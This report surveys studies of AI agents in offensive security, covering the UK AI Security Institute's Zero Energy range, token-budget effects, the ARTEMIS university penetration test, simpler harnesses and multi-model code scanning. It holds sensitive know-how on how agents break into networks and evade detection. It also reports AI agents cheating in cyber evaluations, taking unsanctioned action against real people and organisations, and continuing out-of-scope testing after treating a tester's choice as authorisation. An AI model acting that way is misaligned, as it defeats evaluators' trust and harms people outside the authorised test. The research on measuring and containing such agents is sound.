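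GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can solve this range reliably, but the true success rate could still be below 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting twelve out of twelve.

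AISI gave the agents their objective and no further guidance. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that none of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The open instruction succeeded even though Cloudflare and the British departments had obtained better results by dividing a search into narrow tasks. However, a code scan has no obvious end, whereas an agent in Zero Energy needs one route to one goal and can detect when it has reached it.

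### The conditions behind the result

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that isolate sensitive data such as credentials, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

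A misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the network's outer edge. The models still had no credentials, but Thesis9 notes that they effectively started from assumed compromise, much like the agents in the cloud exercise. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, but poor evidence of whether they could have gained that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

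GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but never solved Zero Energy. An organisation preparing a live test therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on a weakly defended network will also do well on a better-defended one. A failed run also leaves it unclear whether the model lacked security skills or couldn't keep track of a long plan. The organisation would need a different model to fix the first problem, but a harness that stores state better might help with the second.

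Models with downloadable weights matter to organisations that won't send details of their networks to an outside company. In July, AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI has tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so its results don't measure the gap there.

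### How a token limit changes the score

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, steps or hours an agent may use, which keeps tests affordable and lets them compare models under the same conditions. These limits mattered little for earlier models, which stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly. But AISI now has evidence that standard limits may lead evaluators to underestimate what newer models can do on cyber tasks.

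The institute followed this up with a wider study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, in which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models with different token budgets on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Tests with fixed budgets systematically underestimated what the agents could do. Agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, and newer models gained more from a larger budget, as The Decoder reports.

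If one model usually solves a task with 2 million tokens and another usually needs 10 million, a limit of 3 million will make the first look capable and the second almost incapable. With 20 million tokens each, both might solve it nearly every time. The low limit measures how efficiently the models use tokens, which someone reading only the score could mistake for a difference in ability.

AISI's own tests show how much the token limit can matter. On its narrow cyber tasks, which each test a particular skill, AISI has allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used about 29 times as many tokens as one such attempt allows. With the same limit on the range, AISI would probably have recorded repeated failures for a model that succeeds every time.

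AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that the choice of limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. If newer models make better use of a large budget, a test with a small budget will understate the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

When an agent finds nothing in an organisation's own network, it may likewise have got stuck or only reached its token limit. The harness should record which happened, and the team should rerun at least a few unfinished runs with a higher token limit before treating the network as secure. If the longer runs keep making progress, the first limit was too low. If they only repeat earlier attempts, more tokens are unlikely to help, and the team could try a different model or give the agent better information.

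Scores can also be too high when agents cheat. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Somebody therefore has to check how an agent reached its goal before counting the run as a success, just as Mozilla has to check that an agent didn't create the bug it reported.

### From a range to a defended organisation

Some findings from Zero Energy do apply to real networks. A model that can pursue one goal for 15 hours and repair its own tools can probably do the same in an authorised test. The range followed many standard defensive practices, so similar protections may not stop such a model once it is inside a company's network.

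AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it. This is true of the models' ability, but they could succeed less often against a real company, where the protections missing from the test might be switched on and a security team might be watching.

Range scores are especially poor at predicting whether defenders would detect an agent. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a security team on watch around the clock plenty of time to intervene if it noticed the agent's activity. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a study of leading AI systems in several simulated networks, found that they left warning signals when they encountered defences. Their results also varied widely between runs, unlike those of the newer Astra models on Zero Energy.

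*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, measured evasion separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Over this one generation, the ability to break in seems to have grown much faster than the ability to stay hidden. Even so, an organisation that relies on basic alerts may not detect an intrusion, since AISI's basic system missed the agent completely.

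Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy results, because the two groups used different targets and some of Zero Energy's protections were off. It will be hard to say how much of the difference comes from the defences until someone runs the same model against the same network with those protections on and defenders responding.

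The range is also smaller than most company networks, and it has no cloud services, real users or old systems still in use. A larger network would give an agent more possible ways in, but also more to search. AISI's cloud exercise covered some of what Zero Energy lacks, since it used a copy of a platform that people depend on, with its usual monitoring.

An organisation wants to know about every serious attack route, but a model can pass a range by finding only one. Two agents could both score 12 out of 12 even if one used the same weakness every time and the other found six, though the second would be much more useful to a defender. After a successful test, a team could close the route and run the agent again, repeating this until the agent no longer finds a way through. The team would then have a list of repairs and some idea of how much effort each further attack requires.

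Ranges also give little information about whether an agent will stay within the limits of a real test. Zero Energy had no internet connection, so its agents could not reach outside systems. In a separate AISI evaluation that allowed internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, as AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* in August.

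## Agents and professional testers on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and ten security professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university. People depended on these systems, whereas the Zero Energy test a year later had no real users for an agent to harm.

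The agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. But several of them used the same model, so the study is still useful evidence of what a harness adds in live testing.

### The network and the rules

The university's network had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) in 12 subnets. Seven subnets were open to the internet, and testers needed a VPN to reach the other five. The university already scanned for known vulnerabilities every month and had strict patching rules. Every professional still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system.

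Each professional received a flat $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and a virtual machine with security tools. The researchers gave the testers four days of access and asked for at least ten hours of work. The rules prohibited destructive actions and testing outside the listed subnets, but testers could restart a service if an exploit required it. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine.

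A researcher watched every agent in real time and could end its process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network for problems. They saw no agent leave the permitted scope or do anything unsafe. The IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that the defences would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether the agents could have evaded those defences.

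### How testers earned points

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical, and for technical complexity. The complexity score combined two ratings from 1 to 10, for how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*). A tester earned *D* + *E* for exploiting the flaw, or *D* − 0.2*E* for only confirming that the conditions for it were present.

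For example, a flaw with *D* = 2 and *E* = 8 was worth 10 complexity points with an exploit and 0.4 without one. An easier flaw with *D* = 2 and *E* = 2 would have earned 1.6 without an exploit, so the formula gave fewer points for confirming the harder flaw. This scoring suits a study of attacking skill, but an organisation that wants a list of things to fix may care more about severity. On severity alone, the winner and the tester who came fourth would have swapped places.

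### The parts of ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues thought existing harnesses managed context badly, limited the use of sub-agents and contained too little security expertise. They built their own, ARTEMIS, and released it as open source.

ARTEMIS first turns the assignment into a long, nested to-do list. A supervisor, a model with tools for managing other agents, works through the list. It can start a sub-agent, read its logs, send it further instructions or stop it. When a scan finds something interesting, the supervisor can have a sub-agent investigate while the others continue. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, with an average of just under three.

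Each sub-agent is a modified copy of Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions for its task, which suggest tools and tell it how to behave, including staying in scope. Doing this work outside the supervisor leaves more of its context window for the overall plan.

Coding agents often stop early and report back to the user. The ARTEMIS supervisor can also stop before its time is up. When it does, the harness summarises the session, clears the context and starts a new session from the summary. The supervisor keeps notes and can search its own history, so it doesn't have to fit a whole day's work into one context window.

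Before ARTEMIS submits a finding, a triage module checks whether it describes a plausible vulnerability, is in scope and is new. The module then tries to reproduce the flaw. If any check fails, the module returns the finding to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise, it rates the flaw's severity and writes the report.

### GPT-5 in three harnesses

The researchers ran GPT-5 in ARTEMIS, in Codex on its own, and in CyAgent, a simpler harness that other researchers had used for security puzzles. A second ARTEMIS configuration used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents and switched among five supervisor models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each ARTEMIS run lasted 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

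| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total | People outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 2 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
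| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 0 |

Three other systems found nothing. One of them, Incalmo, stalled during early reconnaissance because its task plan was too rigid. Refusals also varied between systems, so a score of zero does not necessarily mean a lack of skill.

GPT-5 scored 53.2 when it ran in ARTEMIS and 38.6 when it ran in Codex, though each score comes from a single run. It beat half the human testers in ARTEMIS but only two in Codex. The scores are a better guide than these counts, which make the difference look clearer than it was, because GPT-5 beat one tester by only 0.2 points in ARTEMIS and lost to another by only 0.4 in Codex.

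Most of the gap between ARTEMIS and Codex came from complexity, because ARTEMIS exploited flaws that required more skill. Codex was only three points behind on severity, and it stopped after less than twenty minutes, while ARTEMIS worked for ten hours. ARTEMIS's sub-agents are built on Codex, so much of the gain probably came from the delegation, task-specific instructions and restarts that ARTEMIS adds. The study can't show which of these features mattered, because the researchers didn't remove them one at a time or restart Codex until it had also worked for ten hours.

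Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap between the two ARTEMIS configurations to the models. But switching among supervisors also changes the harness, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by only 4.2 points in CyAgent. The stronger combination of models may have made better use of the time and structure that ARTEMIS provided.

On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the harness made almost no difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. Solving a puzzle on one machine takes much less planning than testing a network of 8,000 hosts, so someone who had tried ARTEMIS only on Cybench would have concluded that it was hardly worth using.

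The results may be biased in ARTEMIS's favour. Its designers studied how one of the best human testers had approached the network and used what they learned in a second version of the harness. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited from lessons about the test network.

### False reports and costs

The ten people submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. A smaller share of ARTEMIS's findings were valid, especially with GPT-5, even though it has a triage module. One of the five invalid reports with GPT-5 was a duplicate, and three others were about public access to web applications that were all built with the same tool. As with the expenses service, whether that access was a flaw depended on what the organisation intended.

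In another case, ARTEMIS received a success code from the server and wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Repeating the test would have produced the same code, so a better check would have been to request something only a logged-in user could see.

ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour in model fees with GPT-5 and $59 an hour with several models. Lin and colleagues compare this with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average US salary. At those rates, ten hours of ARTEMIS cost about $30 per valid finding with GPT-5 and $66 with several models. The fees for the study's human testers came to $20,000, or about $290 per valid finding. None of these figures includes the cost of the researchers and IT staff who supervised, and an agent that needs someone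 to watch it all day would save much less money.

### Failing to look and failing to recognise

Eight of the ten people found that they could take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface. It searched for known flaws in the TinyPilot software instead, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on.

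Working from the command line sometimes helped ARTEMIS. The human testers gave up on an old server-management page because modern browsers would not open it, but both ARTEMIS configurations reached the page and exploited a flaw there. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one of the best human testers noted a vulnerable directory server and never returned to it. However, the best human testers were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere.

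The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but none of them found more than 13. Most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people, so an organisation that hires a single tester, human or AI, should expect that tester to miss many.

To learn why ARTEMIS had missed certain flaws, the researchers chose four that people had found and gave the GPT-5 configuration increasingly strong hints, with up to two hours at each hint level. The weakest hint identified only the host.

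| Flaw | Host only | Informational | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged email through a university server | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Database access through a web page | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Harmful script stored in a personal profile | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Remote control through TinyPilot | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |

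Telling ARTEMIS which machines to examine was enough for only one of the four flaws, so overlooking the right machines doesn't fully explain the other three. The agent could exploit those three once it had a strong enough hint, but didn't recognise the opportunity without one. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS was limited more by its ability to spot patterns of vulnerability than by its ability to carry out an attack.

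The evidence is thin because each result comes from one attempt and stronger hints didn't always help. The paper's discussion also places the TinyPilot successes at the medium and high levels, which doesn't match its results table. But the agent's other submissions support the conclusion. With the two weakest hints, it often reported several flaws on the host, all of them minor, easy to find or impossible to exploit, and then moved on without finding the target.

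A harness might compensate by sending several agents to the same host, each looking for a different kind of weakness. Cloudflare's hunters already work this way on source code. The agents would get some of the benefit of a hint without anyone having to know the weakness in advance.

A real penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks, so both the people and the agents might have found more if they had been given that long. The winner had also done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving a virtual machine. With ten people and one run of each agent, the study is too small to rank them reliably.

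### Newer models with simpler harnesses

Incalmo, which stalled on the university network, lets a model give higher-level instructions instead of handling many technical details itself. In earlier tests, which Anthropic described in 2025, models with Incalmo fully compromised five of ten simulated networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, they failed almost completely. Incalmo's developers had built some of its tools with those networks in mind, which may be why it did worse on the university network.

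By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of such networks with standard open-source tools, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026). It could do some of the work that the toolkit had done for earlier models.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tried to measure this shift on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. They ran Codex without any security features and compared it with published results for two specialised harnesses using closely matched models:

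| Model | Codex alone, one attempt | Codex alone, two attempts | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | No comparison |

The specialised harnesses added 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points over a single attempt with plain Codex, but a second attempt with plain Codex added more than either harness did. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit for the newer models, but this explains little of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 per task.

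A good harness could still save money. MAPTA spent about $0.21 per task, compared with $0.27 for Codex, which used much of its budget on failed attempts. A longer prompt is not a substitute for a harness, since adding security instructions to Codex's prompt lowered its scores and raised its costs.

Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun the specialised systems, so differences in budget or setup could account for some of the gaps. Their tasks were also separate web applications, each with a hidden piece of text that proved the attack had worked. On a university network, the agent has to decide which of 8,000 machines to attack and when it has found enough.

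### The case for a simple harness

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a harness for testing networks that has 630 lines of code. By Happe and Cito's count, the core of Incalmo has about 4,900. They argue that simpler harnesses have replaced the complex early ones as models have improved. If they are right, specialised security harnesses may be only a temporary remedy for weak models.

Cochise has a planner that maintains a written plan and chooses one task at a time. An executor carries out the task through a machine inside the target network, corrects its own failed commands and returns a summary. The harness then discards the executor and starts the next one with an empty context, so mistakes in the old context don't carry over. ARTEMIS divides the work in much the same way, but it also has parallel sub-agents and a separate triage module.

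Happe and Cito tested Cochise on a practice network of Windows servers with three domains (groups of computers administered together). Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three domains in three of five runs, and at least one domain in the other two. Claude compromised accounts more than twice as fast as Gemini, but at almost seven times the cost per account.

These results show that a small harness is enough for a strong model to take over an easy network. A larger harness might still help, but Happe and Cito didn't test one with the same models. They compare the practice network to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company, and a better system could have improved little on the results there. In pilot runs, an even simpler coding agent gained initial access but couldn't extend the attack through several stages, so some long-term planning was useful, at least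 with the model they tried.

They also give reasons to keep a harness even if models no longer need help with planning. Smaller models that organisations run on their own machines may still need that help. A fixed structure makes runs easier to compare. Detailed logs can show, for example, how much of the budget went on revising the plan. The harness can also enforce scope and approval rules. Cochise runs on a different machine from the one that executes its commands, so the agent can't alter its own settings or logs.

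### Memory and planning

Much of ARTEMIS's design is devoted to keeping track of what its agents have done. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that a review of 111 studies found a need for this, because agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested whether more memory would help two generations of PentestGPT. In the older system, a person typed in commands chosen by Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. The newer system used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran autonomously. It solved all three practice machines in every scored run, while the older one solved only the easiest and completed about half the steps on the other two.

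Lovelace and colleagues warn against crediting either the newer model or the newer harness, because the model, harness, degree of autonomy and memory all changed at once. The machines also have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training.

The memory experiment is more informative because it compared each system with and without an added record of earlier findings. The record didn't improve either system's results. The older system was tested with the record only on the easiest machine, where the record nearly tripled the time the model spent reasoning in each cycle. Forgetting a result never led the newer system to repeat a task, so it didn't need the record.

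Three further runs with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target failed. Each used its full allowance of 60 decisions, mostly on listing and testing the same services in ever finer detail. Two had no recorded attempt at exploitation. Lovelace and colleagues suspect that planning was the obstacle, since the agents kept their findings but didn't turn them into an attack. ARTEMIS's failures to recognise flaws on machines it was already examining may be related.

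Memory can still matter. The agents had little to remember on the three practice machines, whereas an agent that finds a password on one university server may need it on another hours later. But adding memory has drawbacks, so an organisation should first check its logs for signs that the agent is losing information.

### People working with agents

The university study had people and agents work separately. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared testers who could use an agent with testers who worked without AI. The study divided 40 testers into 20 pairs with similar experience, and each tester spent eight hours on an isolated practice network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model.

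The assisted testers averaged 15.3 valid findings, against 5.6 for the unassisted testers, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen assisted testers found flaws in the internal network, as did three unassisted testers. But a tester working without AI had the highest individual score. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result from Hack The Box security challenges, where teams with AI were faster but the best human team solved more.

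Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone. It reported 22 valid findings and scored 76, above the assisted testers' average of about 66, but it never gained access to an internal machine. It kept working on one web application. A tester whose agent had stalled on the same application redirected it to another, and the agent got into the internal network from there. The number of findings would have been a poor measure of how far an attacker could get.

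The assistance also made more work for reviewers, who had to check 411 candidate findings from the assisted group and 139 from the unassisted group. They rejected about a quarter of the assisted group's findings and a fifth of the unassisted group's. Some of the assisted reports attributed a real flaw to the wrong machine or overstated the access the tester had gained.

Testing systems outside the permitted scope was a bigger problem. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers' sessions included out-of-scope actions, compared with two of the unassisted testers' sessions. The assisted sessions included 505 such actions in total, most of them from four people, and the unassisted sessions included eight. In one session, the agent suggested testing a prohibited network and the tester chose that option. The agent treated the choice as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the original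 scope didn't include the network.

Lin and colleagues had seen nothing like this at the university, where each agent had an observer who could cut its connection. In the later experiment, the agent's supervisor was also trying to find as many flaws as possible, and one instruction could set off a long series of actions. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope in software, which even a harness as small as Cochise could do.

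## A controlled comparison of 24 model and harness combinations

The university study suggested that a better harness improves live testing, but each agent's score came from a single run. In October 2026, Giovanni Galea Curmi and Ben Wilde published *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a larger test of the same idea for source-code scanning. They ran each of 24 models twice in one scanner, on the same production code, then changed the instructions and information that the scanner gave to four of the models.

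In all 24 combinations, the scanner passes its work to a coding agent, and each model used only one agent. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, two others in Cursor and one in OpenCode. The remaining 15 ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal program. A gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 could therefore come from the coding agent as well as the model. The 15 models in mini-SWE-agent are easier to compare with one another, and the four-model experiment gives better evidence about harnesses.

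Both researchers work for Georgian, a firm that invests in business technology companies, and Galea Curmi is also at the University of Toronto. An investor in AI companies may have a financial interest in which tools look good. The researchers released their prompts and total counts but withheld the target's name because some of its flaws are still unfixed, so outsiders can't yet check individual findings.

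### Scan, process and revalidate

The scanner, DeepSec, is an open-source harness from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. It works in three main stages:

1. **Scan.** Ordinary software searches the code for text patterns that often appear in security-sensitive places, and selects files for closer study.
2. **Process.** An agent investigates the selected files in batches and reports each suspected flaw with an explanation and a severity.
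3. **Revalidate.** The same model rereads each of its findings in a new session and labels it true, false, already fixed or uncertain.

Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* estimates that 10–20% of the findings are false positives. To get a firmer figure, Galea Curmi and Wilde added their own review. They grouped reports with the same root cause, had a model from a different family read the source code, and required a working proof of concept on an isolated copy before adding a new flaw to the confirmed list.

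This is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion of its own work. But the maintainers did not judge the whole list, and they might consider some of the behaviour an acceptable risk or already block it with protections outside the code.

### Flaws that no model could have read about

The target, which the researchers call Conduit, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI providers. It is written in TypeScript, and the scan selected about 150 of its files. One confirmed flaw let a caller influence which server the gateway contacted, so the gateway might send its AI provider credentials to an attacker.

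Nobody had published Conduit's flaws when the scans took place. Most benchmarks use old vulnerabilities, whose public advisories, discussions and fixes may be in a model's training data, so a model that reports one may only be repeating published information. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that put one leading model's rate of leaked solutions at about 14% on InterCode-CTF, an older set of security puzzles.

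Conduit reduces this risk but does not remove it. Its source code was public, so models' training data may include the faulty lines or similar mistakes from related projects. That data is much less likely to include an explanation of what was wrong.

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on vulnerabilities fixed before and after its training data ends. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with past code changes that introduced flaws into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects. Of the five models that could be tested this way, four did several points worse on the later flaws and one did slightly better. None of the differences was statistically clear, so contamination may have raised the scores a little or not at all.

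### What the 24 configurations found

Across all 48 runs, the researchers confirmed 265 security root causes, which are flaws that each need their own fix. They also confirmed 511 ordinary bugs. The results for half of the models show how widely they varied:

| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | Different flaws in two runs | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 160 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
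| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 130 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 130 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 120 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 129 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 111 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 105 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 93 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 64 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 63 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
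| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 23 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 17 | 34.0% | $0.39 |

GLM-5.3 found the most flaws, but its two runs together covered only 60.4% of the 265. The comparison included no restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't be used to measure the gap between restricted models and those tested.

The 15 models run in mini-SWE-agent found between 11.5 and 121 flaws per run, so the model clearly mattered when the coding agent stayed the same. Size doesn't explain the differences, because Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, found more than four times as many flaws as the slightly larger Gemma.

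The costs combine actual charges with estimates from list prices, and they exclude the later review. They are still accurate enough to show that a run's price is a poor guide to how much it finds. A GPT-5.6 Luna run that cost about $12 found more than a GPT-5.5 run that cost about $108.

The false-report rate is the share of a model's surviving findings that the reviewers could not confirm:

false-report rate = (*FP* + *U* + *B*) / (*TP* + *FP* + *U* + *B*)

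*TP* is the number of confirmed findings and *FP* the number of false ones. *U* counts findings that remained uncertain, and *B* counts those whose proof of concept was blocked. A classical false-positive rate would instead divide by the number of harmless places in the code, which is unknown. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.9% means about six bad findings alongside 95 good ones in each run. MiniMax-M3 produced about 37 bad findings alongside 69.5 good ones, so its users would spend much more time checking them.

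### What the models wrongly rejected

The formula counts only findings that the model itself kept at the revalidate stage, so a model can lower its rate by being strict. To measure how many true findings this strictness removed, the researchers examined the findings that 12 of the models had dropped. These models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and later review classified 680 (55%) as true.

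The real loss was smaller, because models often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another of the same flaw. After removing these duplicates, and counting ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, the reviewers found that the models had kept 3,979 confirmed results and lost 455 entirely. Self-checking had discarded about 10% of the confirmed results, but it had also removed 541 false reports that people would otherwise have had to read.

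DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same false-report rate, but DeepSeek kept 77.4% of its real findings, while Sol kept 98.2%.

The severity ratings were less reliable. The review rated 29 of the 265 flaws critical and 62 high, but the models assigned the initial ratings, and maintainers' feedback suggested that models usually overstate severity. Models can't account for a login check or rate limit that another system applies before a request reaches the code. The UK AI Security Institute's engineers had the same problem with their coding agent's reports.

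### How much a single run misses

The two runs of each model often found different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, *J*, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either. *J* ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. Depending on the model, a single run found on average between 68% and 91% of the flaws found across the two runs.

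These two ranges are the same result in different forms. Suppose each run finds *n* flaws and the two runs have *k* in common. Together they find 2*n* − *k* different flaws, so:

- *J* = *k* / (2*n* − *k*), which rearranges to *k* = 2*nJ* / (1 + *J*).
- The total is then 2*n* − *k* = 2*n* / (1 + *J*).
- Each run's share of the total is *n* divided by 2*n* / (1 + *J*), or (1 + *J*)/2.

With *J* = 0.35 the share is 67.5%, and with *J* = 0.83 it is 91.5%. Both match the reported figures apart from rounding. The formula also works for the average of two runs that found different numbers of flaws. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common, which makes 160 distinct flaws. Its *J* is therefore 82/160, or 0.51, and its average run found 121 of the 160, or 76%.

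Two runs that found equal numbers of flaws, with none in common, would each recover 50% of the combined total, so a share of 68% is worse than it sounds. High agreement between runs isn't necessarily good. Gemma had the highest *J* because its second run found all 19 flaws from its first and only four others.

Two runs are also too few to show how many flaws remain to be found. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) repeated one scan ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image library. Their harness turns past vulnerabilities into rules, uses ordinary software to find code that matches them, and asks a model to judge each match. The ten runs reported 243 different suspected flaws, and only 56 of these appeared in every run, although each run reported a similar number (between 125 and 147).

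On average, one run recovered 55% of the ten-run total, three recovered 76% and five recovered 86%. People later found and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but the matching rules and filters had passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of those five, and the ten runs together reported four. More runs could not recover the other 16. DeepSec's first stage could miss vulnerabilities in the same way, because the agent may never look at a file that the pattern search skips.

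*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for trusting only the findings that recur. Tal, Kloos and colleagues ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript applications, and compared the reports with those of a static analyser that their company, Snyk, sells. Of the 158 Claude findings that the analyser also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 other findings appeared in only one.

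A proof of concept is a better filter for reported flaws than repetition, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct finding. All 25 runs on one application reported a database flaw in a function that printed text and never contacted a database. On another application, all 25 reported a similar flaw that the analyser had missed, and this one was probably real. Dropping every finding that appeared only once would also have discarded many confirmed flaws in the DeepSec study.

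### Combining models

Of Conduit's flaws, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model. An organisation that used only GLM-5.3 would have missed 105 flaws that other models found. A run with GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a ninth as much as one with GLM-5.3, so adding it would be cheap. The study doesn't report which pair of models finds the most flaws together.

The benefit of combining models shrinks quickly after the first few. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on their set of code changes, which also happens to contain 265 flaws. The best model found 207 of them, and the top three together found about nine in ten. All eight combined found 242, only one more than the top four combined.

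All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, they would probably have had none in common, so this fits the earlier evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In 68% of misses, the agent reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A benchmark that scored only the location would have counted many of these as successes, and so might a team that compared models by the files they flagged.

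For a team with a fixed budget, several runs of a cheap model may be more useful than one run of an expensive one. In the Pillow test, with the same list of possible flaws, a GPT-5 mini run cost about $161 and a GPT-5.5 run cost $900. One GPT-5 mini run included 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported, and ten runs included at least 97%. However, these reports were unconfirmed, and the model only had to judge places that the rules had already selected. A cheap model might do much worse if it had to decide where to look.

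### Does code structure help weak models most?

The main claim about harnesses in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* is that information about a program's structure helps weaker models but does little for the strongest. The researchers used CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a searchable database, to map each batch of files. The map showed which functions call one another, where outside input enters and which sensitive operations that input might reach.

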